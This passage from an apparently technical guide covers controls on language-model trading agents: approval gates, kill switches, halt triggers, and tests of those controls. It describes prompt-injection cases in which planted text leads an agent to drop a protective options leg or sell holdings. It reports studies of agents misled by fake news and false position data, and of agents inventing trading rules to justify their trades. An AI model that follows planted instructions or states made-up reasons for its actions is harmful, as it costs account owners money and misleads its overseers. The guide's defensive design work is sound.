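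Reviewers are much less useful when the mistake looks normal. In the earlier example, an agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys one with a $95 strike to limit the loss. Suppose planted text persuades the agent to leave out the second put. The ticket then has one fewer line and shows a premium of at least $100, so it may look slightly better than the correct order. Wang and Saxena point out that a customer would see a routine ticket that collects a premium. Adding a line for the worst-case loss would help a lot, because it would show $9,900 instead of $400. But no ticket can show the planted text that led to the order, and few customers can tell whether an option's implied volatility is reasonable.

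Fatigue is the other problem. If an agent proposes 40 orders a day and one in 200 is bad, the reviewer will see a bad order about once every five trading days, after approving some 200 good ones. By then, approving may have become a habit, as dismissing warnings apparently had for the Citigroup trader. Brokers do not appear to publish how often customers refuse an agent's orders, so the size of this effect is unknown.

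The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. The user can approve a budget, such as up to $2,000 of Ford today, which the gate then enforces. The gate can request separate approval only for unusual orders, such as those in a new instrument or with a worst-case loss above a threshold. The gate, rather than the model, has to identify these orders, because a model that has misread its instructions will probably classify its order as routine.

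A builder can also measure the reviewer's attention by occasionally inserting a fake ticket that anyone reading it would refuse. The gate must mark the ticket as fake in its own records so that it can never become a live order. If the reviewer approves two out of five such tickets, the builder should set the caps as if nobody were checking.

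## Stopping a system that is already trading

Blocking an agent's next order does not cancel the orders it has already sent. If an agent goes wrong at 11:00 with eight orders still open, stopping it requires blocking further orders, cancelling those eight and determining what the account now holds.

### What counts as a kill switch

FIA defines a kill switch as a control that immediately disables all trading for a participant or group, typically by blocking new orders and cancelling every working one. Some versions still allow orders that reduce risk. Four other controls are easy to confuse with it.

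| Control | New orders | Working orders | Who it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected order | The gate refuses one, and the next may pass | Stay in the market | One order |
| Pause on new positions | Only orders that reduce risk can pass | Those that would add risk should go | One agent or account |
| Kill switch | The gate or broker refuses all or nearly all of them | Cancelled | One agent, account or firm |
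| Cancel-on-disconnect | Can resume after reconnection | The exchange tries to cancel them | One connection |
| Exchange trading halt | The exchange may accept them but does not match them | Usually stay, unfilled | Everyone trading the instrument |

Wang and colleagues' prediction-market agent uses the second kind. When the account has fallen too far from its peak value, the code stops opening new positions but leaves existing ones alone. A pause like this should also cancel working orders that would add to a position, because they can still fill after the pause begins.

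Cancel-on-disconnect protects a trader whose connection fails, but it doesn't stop an agent that is looping over a healthy connection. FIA wants it to be optional because cancelling orders sometimes adds risk. Retail customers often can't get it because, according to FIA, brokers typically cannot pass a customer's disconnection on to the exchange. The customer has to ask the broker to cancel the orders, which may keep filling in the meantime.

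### The shutdown sequence

A full stop takes five steps:

1. Block new orders. The gate saves the halt to disk and refuses everything from then on, including orders that a person has approved but the gate has not yet sent. This has to come first, because an agent that finds its orders cancelled may simply place them again.
2. Cancel the working orders. Parent orders go before their children, since execution software that is still running may replace each cancelled child with a new one.
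3. Confirm each cancellation. The gate follows every order until the broker reports it as filled, cancelled or rejected. A few seconds later it requests the list of open orders again, in case an order released just before the halt reached the broker after the cancellations did.
4. Reconcile positions. The gate compares its own record with the broker's fills and holdings.
5. Decide whether to hold the positions, hedge them or close them.

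Orders can fill throughout steps 2 and 3. Suppose the account holds 600 shares and has a working order to sell 200. The gate requests a cancellation, but the order fills before the request arrives, which leaves 400 shares. If the gate skipped the reconciliation and sold 600 shares to close the position, the account would end up short 200. In a falling market, buy orders are more likely to fill than sell orders, so an account may end the shutdown with more stock than it started with.

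Cboe's futures exchange lets a firm combine the first two steps by attaching a lockout to a mass cancellation. The exchange then rejects the firm's new orders until someone resets the lockout, so a late order cannot enter the market after the cancellations.

Cancelling everything can also remove an order protecting the account, such as one to sell a holding if its price drops to $45. A builder can exempt such orders if they cannot take the position past zero and are unrelated to the fault. If the gate can't confirm both conditions, it should cancel the orders and alert the owner that the holding is unprotected.

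### Hold, hedge or close

Holding the open position requires no trades but leaves the account exposed to the market. A hedge, such as buying puts on the stock, limits further losses, but its correct size depends on the position and the price, both of which may be uncertain after a fault. Closing the position ends the exposure at whatever price the market offers.

The best evidence against having a kill switch sell everything automatically comes from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which measured how three language models trade a stock position and then simulated a market containing hundreds of agents that behave like them. When agents stopped trading after a 3% loss, 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model no longer worsened a crash that began elsewhere. The price fell by 9.2%, as it would have without them, instead of 17.3%. When agents instead sold their holdings after a 3% loss, 400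 of 450 price shocks grew into falls of more than 50%, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own loss limits.

In the simulation, holding was better than trading without controls even when the bad news was true. When the stock's value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held. This result depends on the simulated market, where other traders always buy a stock that falls below its value, whereas a real stock can keep falling.

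These agents all held the same stock, but one customer selling 300 shares of a large company would hardly move the price. For a single account, the stronger objection to automatic selling is that the software may be responding to an error. When Berkshire Hathaway's shares appeared to trade at $185.10 one morning, an account with one share would have shown a loss of more than $627,000. Halting an agent because of that price would have cost very little, but selling automatically could have been extremely expensive.

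I would therefore leave step 5 to a person in most cases. Automatic closing is easier to justify when keeping the position open is clearly more dangerous, as with an uncovered call, which has no maximum loss. Even then, the gate should take the quantity from the reconciled position and use limit orders inside a price collar.

### What should trigger a halt

The thresholds below are only illustrations, and each builder has to set them for the account.

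| Trigger | Example | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss | The account is down $2,000 since the day began | Pause new positions |
| Fall from peak value | The account is 10% below its highest value | Pause new positions |
| Repeated rejections | The gate refuses five orders in ten minutes | Halt that agent |
| Position mismatch | The gate's record and the broker's still differ after 30 seconds | Halt the account |
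| Lost data | The price feed has been silent for three seconds | Block new orders, and cancel working ones if the silence lasts a minute |
| Lost heartbeat | The gate has sent no signal for 15 seconds | A separate program halts the account |
| Human command | The owner presses "stop" | Halt everything at once |

All seven should stop orders without waiting for anyone's approval. FIA suggests sending alerts before a customer reaches a daily loss limit, so that the broker and customer can discuss what to do. That suits a trading firm with staff at their desks, but an agent's owner may be asleep when the alert arrives.

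The daily loss has to include losses on positions the account still holds. If an agent has lost $300 on completed sales and is down $1,700 on a stock it hasn't sold, the loss is $2,000. A gate that counted only completed sales would let the agent avoid the limit by never selling a losing stock. The gate also has to subtract deposits, or a transfer of $1,500 into the account would hide most of the loss.

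A daily limit misses slow losses. An agent that loses $1,500 a day never reaches a $2,000 limit, but it will have lost $10,500 after seven days. A limit on the account's fall from its peak value catches this. If *W* is the account's current value and *W*max its highest so far, the fall is (*W*max − *W*) / *W*max. For an account that started at $100,000, a 10% limit would stop this agent on the seventh day.

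Repeated rejections often mean that the model has misread its instructions or is resubmitting variations of an order it should abandon. They can also come from a collar that is too narrow for a fast market, so halting only that agent is usually enough.

Some builders may want to add a trigger based on market prices. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested one that froze new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three standard deviations within a minute. It worked against all the simulated shocks, but it also went off in calm markets because the agents' own trades moved the price. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

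An exchange's trading pauses are a poor substitute for these triggers. Under the US Limit Up-Limit Down system, a large stock normally has to trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The researchers simulated this system with a 5% band and a false headline that made agents sell. Trading did not pause in any of the 300 runs, because the orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

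### How much to stop

A halt can cover one agent, one account or every account a firm runs. The narrowest halt that is certain to contain the fault does the least damage, because other agents may be managing positions that need attention. If the cause is unclear, the halt should start wide. For example, a position mismatch could come from any agent in the account or from the gate.

If the gate has no record of which agent sent each order, the only way to stop one agent is to cancel every agent's orders. The UK text of RTS 6, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for every order they send. A builder can do the same by including the agent's name in the gate's record of each order.

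ESMA describes a similar range of responses to monitoring alerts. A firm may stop using an algorithm for one instrument or one client, stop using it altogether, withdraw from a market, or use the kill functionality.

Agents that depend on each other should stop together. If one agent buys shares and another hedges them, halting only the hedging agent lets the buying agent build up an unhedged position.

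### When the model or its computer has failed

A kill switch has to work independently of the model, because a model told to "stop" in the chat may be in the middle of a long task, may misunderstand the message or may never receive it. None of the 15 academic designs reviewed in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. Xia and colleagues found that papers often mention kill switches but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce. Products do slightly better. Of the 22 options systems Wang and Saxena scored that can place orders, five have monitoring with a kill switch that the model does not control.

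A switch in the gate works even when the model is unresponsive, but the gate's computer can also fail. A watchdog, a small program on a different machine and network, can cover this case. The gate sends it a heartbeat every five seconds, and if three in a row fail to arrive, the watchdog cancels the account's orders through its own connection to the broker.

The heartbeat might also stop because the link between the two machines has broken while the gate is still trading. To cover this, the watchdog can give the gate permission to trade that expires after 30 seconds unless the watchdog renews it. If the link breaks, the permission expires and the gate stops trading by itself.

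The watchdog needs its own login, ideally one that can cancel orders but not place them. Unless new orders are getting past the gate, it is better to cancel working orders before revoking the agent's access to the broker. Revoking access first stops new orders, but it may leave the working ones in the market and take away the gate's ability to cancel them.

Exchanges offer their members tools that work independently of the members' own systems. CME Group lets members block new orders and cancel open ones at several levels, and can also cancel orders automatically when a connection ends normally. Under FCA rules, a trading venue can use kill functionality at the request of a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

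A retail customer has to go through the broker. The customer should know how to cancel orders in the broker's phone app and have the number of the broker's trading desk written down, since both still work when the home network is down.

### Who may start it again

Many servers automatically restart a program that crashes. If the gate keeps the halt only in memory, a restart will lift it. The gate should therefore read its state from disk before accepting any order, and treat a missing or unreadable state as a halt.

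The gate must also keep the figures its triggers use through a restart. Suppose the daily loss limit is $2,000 and the account starts the day at $100,000, so trading halts at $98,000. If a restart makes the gate treat $98,000 as the day's starting value, the agent can lose another $2,000 before the next halt. Five such restarts would allow a total loss of $12,000.

A pause for lost data can end automatically once the feed has been healthy for a minute or so, because software can test that condition. A person should lift the other halts, and only after finding the cause. The model must have no tool for lifting them.

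Goldman Sachs's accidental options orders in 2013 show why the choice of person matters. The circuit breakers worked until staff lifted them, and staff kept doing so for two minutes after the market opened, according to SEC Actions. The Star's *goldman settles sec charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted the blocks by hand because they believed they had the authority and nobody objected.

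The lack of objections meant little, because colleagues may not have known about the blocks or the reason for them. A firm should name the people who can lift a halt and require a second person to agree. At Cboe's futures exchange, only the firm that activated a kill switch or the exchange's own trade desk can reset it. FIA also recommends that a trader not be able to override a kill switch the broker has activated.

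Someone running an agent at home has no second person to ask, but a written checklist and an hour's delay can partly make up for this. The agent can then restart in human-approval mode, so that a fault the owner missed leads to a strange request instead of a trade.

### Why a halt does not cap the loss

Suppose a $100,000 account reaches its $2,000 loss limit on Tuesday afternoon and trading halts while it still holds $50,000 of one stock. The halt works, and the agent sends no more orders. Overnight the company reports poor results, and on Wednesday the stock opens 10% lower. The account loses another $5,000, bringing the total loss to $7,000, three and a half times the limit.

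A stop-loss order at the broker would not have helped much. It becomes a market order once the price reaches a set level, and the first price available on Wednesday was 10% lower. Selling on Tuesday would have avoided the loss but given up any gain if the results had been good.

The size of the position is what determines the further loss. If *H* is the loss at which the account halts, *V* the value of the stock it still holds and *g* the fall at the next opening, the total loss is:

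*H* + *g* × *V*

An owner who wants to lose no more than $4,000 in total, even if the stock opens 10% lower, can hold at most ($4,000 − $2,000) / 0.10 = $20,000 of it overnight. For a 20% fall, the maximum is $10,000. A position cap can enforce these limits, but the owner still has to guess how large a fall to prepare for.

Buying a put sets a firmer limit on the loss. Puts on the whole holding with a strike 5% below Tuesday's price would have limited the overnight loss to $2,500 plus the cost of the puts. The formula gives no maximum loss for a short position in shares, because there is no limit to how far a price can rise.

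### Whether good controls make a kill switch redundant

RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have kill functionality. FIA describes using a kill switch as a qualitative decision and a last resort, for when other actions have failed or are not feasible. It says a kill switch "may ultimately be considered redundant" if the trader, the broker and the exchange all run adequate pre-trade controls.

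A pre-trade control rejects bad orders and lets good ones through, whereas a kill switch stops both. A firm that has just bought shares could be worse off if someone halts its trading before it can hedge them.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) takes the opposite position and calls an effective kill switch "essential", particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. Pre-trade controls catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated, but a person can use a kill switch without knowing what has gone wrong. Knight Capital's staff spent much of 45 minutes looking for a fault while the system kept trading. ESMA does not insist on a single button for all of a firm's systems, but it expects a single decision to be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

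FIA also encourages firms to build kill switches as a final backstop, so the two positions are fairly close. FIA mainly argues that a well-controlled firm should rarely need one.

Most trading agents do not meet FIA's condition. Only 10 of the 22 order-placing systems in Wang and Saxena's sample enforce any pre-trade limit outside the model. The case for a kill switch is therefore stronger for agents than for the firms FIA had in mind. But FIA's argument is still useful after a halt, since each use of the switch probably means an earlier control was missing or too loose.

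Regulators are also considering halts across multiple firms. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that simulations could be used to explore whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. To stop only the faulty agents, exchanges would need to know which model sent each order, and orders do not generally include that information. Halting all trading would be simpler, but it would also block buyers who might have stopped prices from falling further.

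## Harmful orders that pass every limit

Suppose an agent holds 300 shares of a company and reads a false report that its chief executive has resigned. The agent proposes to sell all 300 at the current price of $50. The order is small, uses an up-to-date price and does not duplicate an earlier one. It also qualifies for the gate's exemptions for orders that reduce exposure.

A limit compares an order with a number, so it cannot test whether the reason for the order is sound. The reason may be bad because the model misjudged accurate information, received false information, or was misled by how someone presented true information. A defence against one of these problems can be useless against the others.

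### Losing money within the limits

An agent can lose most of an account without anyone deceiving it. The largest record of agents trading real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, which DX Research Group ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put the cryptocurrency ether into 3,505 separate accounts, called vaults. One language model traded 12 small cryptocurrencies for all the vaults, following each user's settings.

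*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could trade but not withdraw money. Code outside the model capped the size of each trade and how far its price could slip, and rejected any token not on an approved list.

Most users still lost money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median vault returned 0.49 times what its owner had put in, and that only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the losses were very uneven. Fees probably explain much of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so 30 trades of a vault's whole balance would use up half of it (1 − 0.977³⁰) even if prices never moved. A cap on daily traded value would slow the loss to fees.

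The agents' stated reasons were often unsound. In tests before the launch, 57% of sell decisions cited a rule the model had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Changes to the prompt reduced this to 3%. With real money, Barton and colleagues still found fabrication in 13.3% of trades, though the rate fell to 6.1% over the three weeks. A gate cannot catch these trades, because a sell order based on an invented rule has the same fields as any other sell order.

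Limits on individual bets can also miss the combined loss when related bets fail together. In Prediction Arena, code capped each market at 15% of the account, but Zhang and colleagues report that one Grok model lost 9% of its account in just over five hours when several related bets settled against it. Losses on unrelated bets can add up too. Five bets in a row, each worth 15% of the remaining account, cost 56% of the original account if they all fail.

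Stock-trading contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models in four Alpha Arena contests lost about a third of their combined capital on US technology stocks, and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. The contests lasted only two weeks, so they are weak evidence about any single model.

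Newer models may not do much better. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations to three models, including Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

On their later platform, most accounts trade simulated money at live prices. The median agent borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times its stake, whether markets were calm or volatile. As a result, the platform forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Asking the model to state how far the price was from a forced closure did not change the position sizes it chose.

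A fixed exit, which closed each position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, worked better. It improved the result by an average of 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing very large losses, but it did not make the agents profitable. Controls like these limit the losses from bad judgement without correcting it. When Wang and colleagues replayed their prediction-market bets with equal stakes, the risk checks similarly reduced the loss from 10.7% to 4.7%.

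### False news

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested how three language models manage a single stock position. All three sold everything after one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of Emulex, a technology company, in 16 minutes. Human investors believed that release too, so the weakness is not unique to models.

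*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of fake news on trading agents by replaying a month of prices for about 100 large US stocks. The agents started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools made 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% when the researchers added fake news.

The agent's largest holding reached 80% of the account with real news and 77% with fake news. A concentration cap would have limited the holding in both cases, but it could not have detected whether the news behind the trades was real or fake.

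Another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, never put more than 19% of the account into one stock. It made 5.8% with the fake news, compared with roughly 1% in separate runs without tampering. One month's return is a noisy measure of the harm false news does.

### False account data

In its most damaging experiment, TradeTrap gave the agents false reports of their own holdings but did not alter the market data. The actual trading records stayed correct.

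The agent that chose its own tools kept buying one stock because the report always showed that it held none. The stock rose, and the agent's return increased from 7.8% to 9.8%, but its largest holding also grew from 39% of the account to 63%. An owner who looked only at the profit would have concluded that the agent was working well.

The agent with the fixed sequence kept selling shares because the report always showed that it owned some. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent built up an ever larger short position in a rising market. It lost 61% of the account, compared with a gain of 0.9% without the tampering. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital.

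These results come from one replayed month, so the exact figures matter less than the mechanism. A bug or an old snapshot of the account could cause the same behaviour without an attacker.

The gate has to read positions from the broker, never from the agent. Suppose an account that must not go short holds 100 shares, and the agent's data always shows 100. The agent sells 100 shares, then proposes to sell 100 more. A gate that uses the broker's figure computes 0 − 100 = −100 and rejects the order. A gate that uses the agent's figure computes 100 − 100 = 0 and passes this sale and every later one like it.

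Checking the position cap against the broker's figure would not immediately stop the agent that kept buying, because its orders might stay below the cap for some time. The gate can catch the problem earlier by requiring the agent to include its current position with each order. If the agent gives its position as zero shares and the broker reports 40, the gate should refuse the order and alert the owner.

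### True information that misleads

A market commentary can contain only accurate facts, and so pass a fact-check, but still lead an agent to place a harmful order. For example, it might stress how often a strategy makes money and leave out how much it loses when it fails.

Options agents are especially vulnerable because they can be right about the direction of a stock and still lose money. Wang and Saxena give the example of a 30-day call bought before a scheduled announcement, when its implied volatility is 80%. If the share price and the strike are both $100, the Black–Scholes model values one contract at about $913. If good news then lifts the stock 5%, but implied volatility falls to 25% because the uncertainty is over, the contract is worth about $609. The buyer would profit only if the stock rose by more than 8.7%.

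A true article about the announcement's potential importance might be enough to prompt this purchase. The order would be an ordinary size at a normal market price, and it could lose no more than the premium. Misleading text can do more damage if it leads an agent to leave the protective put out of a spread. In the earlier example, that omission raised the possible loss from $400 to $9,900.

Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money in any way, so there is no real case of this kind to study yet. They could still measure whether existing agents have safeguards that would prevent such a loss.

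### What 26 options agents check

Their survey, published in October 2026, began with 765 GitHub projects. A keyword filter left 468, and the researchers read all of them. They kept the 215 that had enough documentation to assess and in which a language model uses options data to make, propose or approve decisions about options. Most of the rest were not trading systems, did not use a language model for the decisions, or were copies of other projects.

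They then scored 26 systems in depth, 14 of them from the 215 projects. The sample contains all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems they found, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen for variety.

Each system received one of three scores on each of 18 safeguards. A safeguard scores "full" if code, configuration or the platform's policy enforces it outside the model. It scores "partial" if it depends on the model following an instruction, if it is optional, or if the agent can clear it. It scores "none" if it doesn't appear in the public documents. A loss limit would therefore score "full" in a gate but "partial" in the prompt.

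| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Compute and enforce a maximum loss before entry | 4 of the 22 |
| Authenticate their text sources | 0 of 26 |
| Cross-check their market data | 0 of 26 |
| Separate data from instructions outside the model | 0 of 26 |

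Ten systems allow an unbounded loss and have either no approval step or one that the agent can bypass. Three broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull, accept uncovered options with no approval step and no limit outside the model. Webull's code contains limits on value and quantity, but its options tools never call them.

The figure of 10 out of 22 overstates how well the systems are guarded. It counts mandatory human approval as a limit, which is apparently how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualify. Six of the ten also come from the group chosen for variety, and only four of the other 15 systems that can place orders enforce a limit. A limit on size also does not necessarily bound the loss, since four of the 13 systems with unbounded loss have a limit that received a full score.

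### The best-guarded systems have few users

Two small projects, alpaca-options-agent (zero stars) and Agentic-Trader (three stars), each enforce eight of the 18 safeguards outside the model, more than any broker interface or popular project. In alpaca-options-agent, code checks each possible trade before the model considers it, and all the model can do is decline trades the code has approved. The project sends every spread as one order, so a spread can't be sent without its protective leg. It trades only on a paper account.

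Any customer can turn on the broker interfaces, but none of the interfaces enforces more than three of the 18 safeguards. The two most popular open-source platforms, openalgo and lumibot, have more than 2,000 stars each. Openalgo enforces two safeguards and lumibot enforces none. Lumibot partially meets 17 of the 18, mostly through rules in the prompt and settings that the user can switch on.

This is probably partly because a small project can hard-code limits for a single strategy, whereas a broker or general platform has to serve customers with many strategies. But a platform could still let each customer set a maximum loss, so this does not excuse the lack of one.

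The researchers picked nine unpopular projects for their designs and did not score the other 201 eligible projects, so the results also don't show that unpopular projects are usually safer. The comparison may be unfair to the brokers too, because an agent interface's documentation need not describe the checks that the broker runs on all orders under the Market Access Rule.

The scores are based on documented designs rather than running systems, so an undocumented safeguard counts as absent, and a documented one that a user has switched off counts as present. One person scored the initial systems, a language model helped to score 13 that the researchers added later, and no second person scored them independently. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by the same two researchers, a language model's ratings differed from those of human experts on 53% of individual judgements.

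Some scores near the line between full and partial could therefore be wrong. The finding that source checks are absent is more certain, because 18 of the 26 systems document none and the other eight rely on an instruction to the model.

### Which defences must detect the manipulation

Four defences address different parts of the problem.

| Defence | Misjudgement | False information | True but misleading information | Has to detect the manipulation? |
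|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source checks | No effect | Can stop the order | No effect | Yes |
| Separating data from instructions | No effect | Stops planted commands only | No effect | No, if code enforces the separation |
| Only orders with bounded loss | Limits the loss per order | Limits the loss per order | Limits the loss per order | No |
| Separately funded account | Limits the total loss | Limits the total loss | Limits the total loss | No |

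**Source checks** can confirm who published a report or whether an independent source supports it. A digital signature can show that a report came from a news agency, but the agency may have fallen for a hoax. A second source helps with this only if it has done its own checking, since websites that copy the same press release will repeat any error in it.

None of the 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes both kinds of check. A builder could start with the costliest decisions by holding any news-driven order to sell a whole position until a company filing or a second reporter confirms the news. But if the news is true, the price may fall while the agent waits.

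**Separating data from instructions** protects against commands planted in text the agent reads. In a design called CaMeL, software works out the steps from the user's request and treats everything the agent reads afterwards as data, which cannot add steps. A planted command to sell the account's holdings then has no effect, even if nobody notices it. Other methods, which mark outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it, are weaker because the model may still follow those instructions.

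But news is supposed to influence a trading agent's decisions. If the user has asked it to sell on bad news, a false report of bad news will still lead to a sale, even with perfect separation.

**Restricting the account to orders with bounded loss** works whether the cause is an attack, a hoax or bad judgement, because the gate or broker examines only the order. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers give agents their own options approval level, separate from the customer's, that excludes uncovered options. FINRA's rule bases approval on the customer's experience and finances, which don't indicate how the customer's software will trade.

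One broker's decision can protect many agents. Of the 215 eligible projects, 136 name Alpaca, which rejects uncovered options orders from everyone. A similar restriction would remove the unbounded loss from six of the eight broker interfaces.

A bounded loss can still be large. If an agent drops the protective put from a spread and the account holds $10,000 in cash, the remaining order is a cash-secured put, which Alpaca and Robinhood allow and which could lose $9,900. The ban on uncovered options therefore needs to be paired with a dollar cap on the maximum loss. With a $500 cap, the gate would pass the complete spread and reject the cash-secured put, regardless of why the agent changed the order.

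**A separately funded account** limits the total loss from an agent's orders. Each vault in DX Terminal Pro worked this way, as did each model's $10,000 account in Prediction Arena. The agents lost a large share of the money in these accounts, but they had no access to the rest of their owners' savings.

This limit holds only if the account cannot borrow, sell short or sell uncovered options. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options for its clients. After the price of gas jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more. The short seller in TradeTrap also built up positions worth several times the money in its account. The agent's account should also be unable to draw on the buying power of the owner's main account.

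Together, the two restrictions limit how much the owner can lose. Suppose an owner puts $2,000 into an account that allows only spreads, and the broker sets aside the maximum loss on each one. The agent can then hold at most five spreads that could lose $400 each. Even if misleading text influenced every decision, the owner would lose about $2,000 at most, provided the agent closes each spread as a whole before expiry. Automatic transfers into the account would remove that limit, so the owner should add money only by hand, after reviewing what happened to the last deposit.

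Keeping accounts separate protects their owners but not the market. On 1 March, 1,544 of the DX Terminal Pro vaults bought the same token within one hour, each within its own limits. Agents could also sell together after a false headline. In the simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. A customer's gate can't prevent this because it has no information about other accounts. A broker has that information and could slow agents' orders when an unusual number of agents start selling the same stock.

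## Testing the controls and measuring what they cost

A limit can fail because the code doesn't enforce it or because the number is too high to stop anything. Test orders with known results can reveal faulty code, but they can't show whether $5,000 was a sensible cap. To judge that, a builder needs data on the agent's normal orders and an idea of how much the account can afford to lose. A limit that is too low also blocks good orders.

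### Test orders with known results

The basic test is a list of orders whose correct results the builder has worked out in advance. Each check needs at least one order just under the limit, one exactly at it and one just over. The examples below assume that the stock's reference price is $50, unless the table gives another, and that the gate should pass an order exactly at a limit.

| Check and limit | Starting point | Just under: pass | At the limit: pass | Just over: refuse |
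|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order quantity, 500 shares | A $5 stock | Buy 499 | Buy 500 | Buy 501 |
| Order value, $5,000 | No earlier orders | 100 shares at $49.99 | 100 shares at $50.00 | 100 shares at $50.01 |
| Position, 550 shares | 380 held, 120 in working buy orders | Buy 49 | Buy 50 | Buy 51 |
| Price collar, 2% | No earlier orders | Bid $50.99 | Bid $51.00 | Bid $51.01 |
| Quote age, 2 seconds | A healthy feed | 1.9 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
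| Intended quantity, 100 shares | 60 filled, none working | Buy 39 | Buy 40 | Buy 41 |
| Maximum loss on an options order, $400 | Sell a $100 put, buy a $95 put | Premium of $1.01 | Premium of $1.00 | Premium of $0.99 |
| Message throttle, 3 orders a minute | No earlier orders | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |

Testing an order exactly at the limit shows whether a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most". It also catches rounding errors. Most programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as very slightly more than 0.3, which is enough for a control to refuse a valid order. Storing money in whole cents avoids this.

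Each test order should break only one limit. An order for 501 shares of a $50 stock is worth $25,050, so the value cap would reject it even if the quantity check were missing. The quantity tests therefore use a $5 stock. Each test should also compare the rejection reason the gate returns with the expected one, and check the simulated broker's list of orders to confirm that nothing arrived.

For checks without a numeric limit, the tests should confirm that the gate refuses an instrument that isn't on the permitted list, a missing price, a misspelt mode and any new order during a halt. A gate that refused everything would score well on these tests, so the test list also needs orders that must pass in awkward circumstances, such as a sale of 100 shares from an account that holds 1,200 against a cap of 1,000.

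These tests don't need a language model, because the builder can write the messages by hand. One run of each test is normally enough, since the gate is ordinary code. But handwritten messages don't show that the agent's real orders go through the gate. Wang and Saxena therefore want builders of options agents to try known manipulations on the agent in a paper account, with its orders taking the same route as real ones. They also want builders to release the results with the code, including the most that each order could have lost.

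A live gate needs a test too, preferably one that costs little if the gate fails. The builder can briefly lower a cap to $1 and order one share of a stock that trades for a few dollars. If the share arrives in the account, the cap is not connected. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have failed a test like this. FINRA lists checking that hard blocks trigger as an effective practice for brokers, and suggests scenarios such as a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security.

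### Causing faults on purpose

The tests above assume that the feed, the broker and the gate's computer all work. Fault injection means deliberately breaking one of them in a simulator to see what the gate does.

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Dead feed | Stop the price messages but leave the connection open | The gate soon refuses new orders and still allows cancellations |
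| Timeout | Have the simulated broker fill an order and withhold its reply | The account has bought the intended quantity once, and the gate's record agrees |
| Restart | End the gate's process just after it sends an order | The same as for a timeout, and any halt is still in force |
| Missing limit | Delete one cap from the settings | The gate refuses every order that the cap covers |

The restart test needs several versions because a crash before the gate saves an order has different consequences from a crash after the gate sends one.

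In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) ran tests of this kind on software that carries out language models' tool calls. The tools updated support tickets and similar records rather than placing trades, but an unanswered request poses the same problem. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them under ten types of fault, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, then checked the results against a separate record of what had happened to the tickets.

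In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the three simpler versions of the software each repeated an action 117 times. The full version, which used idempotency keys, a saved record of each action and a reconciliation step, repeated none. With only the reconciliation step removed, the software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the action, it could not determine whether the action had taken place. A test that counts only duplicate orders would miss this fault, which in a trading gate would leave capacity reserved for an order that had already filled.

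The full version of these safeguards ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one, or 3 actions a second on the slower machine. That delay would matter little for an agent that takes 20 seconds to decide, but it might matter to a broker serving thousands of agents. The safeguards also made the software depend on its own records. When Xu caused writes to those records to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A builder should therefore also test what the gate does when its disk is full.

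Faults affect the agent as well as the gate. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded tool responses and reran agents with one of 12 faults added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. The weakest agent usually failed by confidently using a wrong result rather than by crashing. Adding retries raised its success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, it succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever fix the researchers tried. This is a good reason for the gate to check how old the data is.

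### Replaying recorded sessions

The gate logs every proposal, along with the data and limits it used. After changing the gate, the builder can run last month's proposals through the new version and look at every order whose result has changed. If the builder changed only the price collar, a different result from a position check means something has gone wrong.

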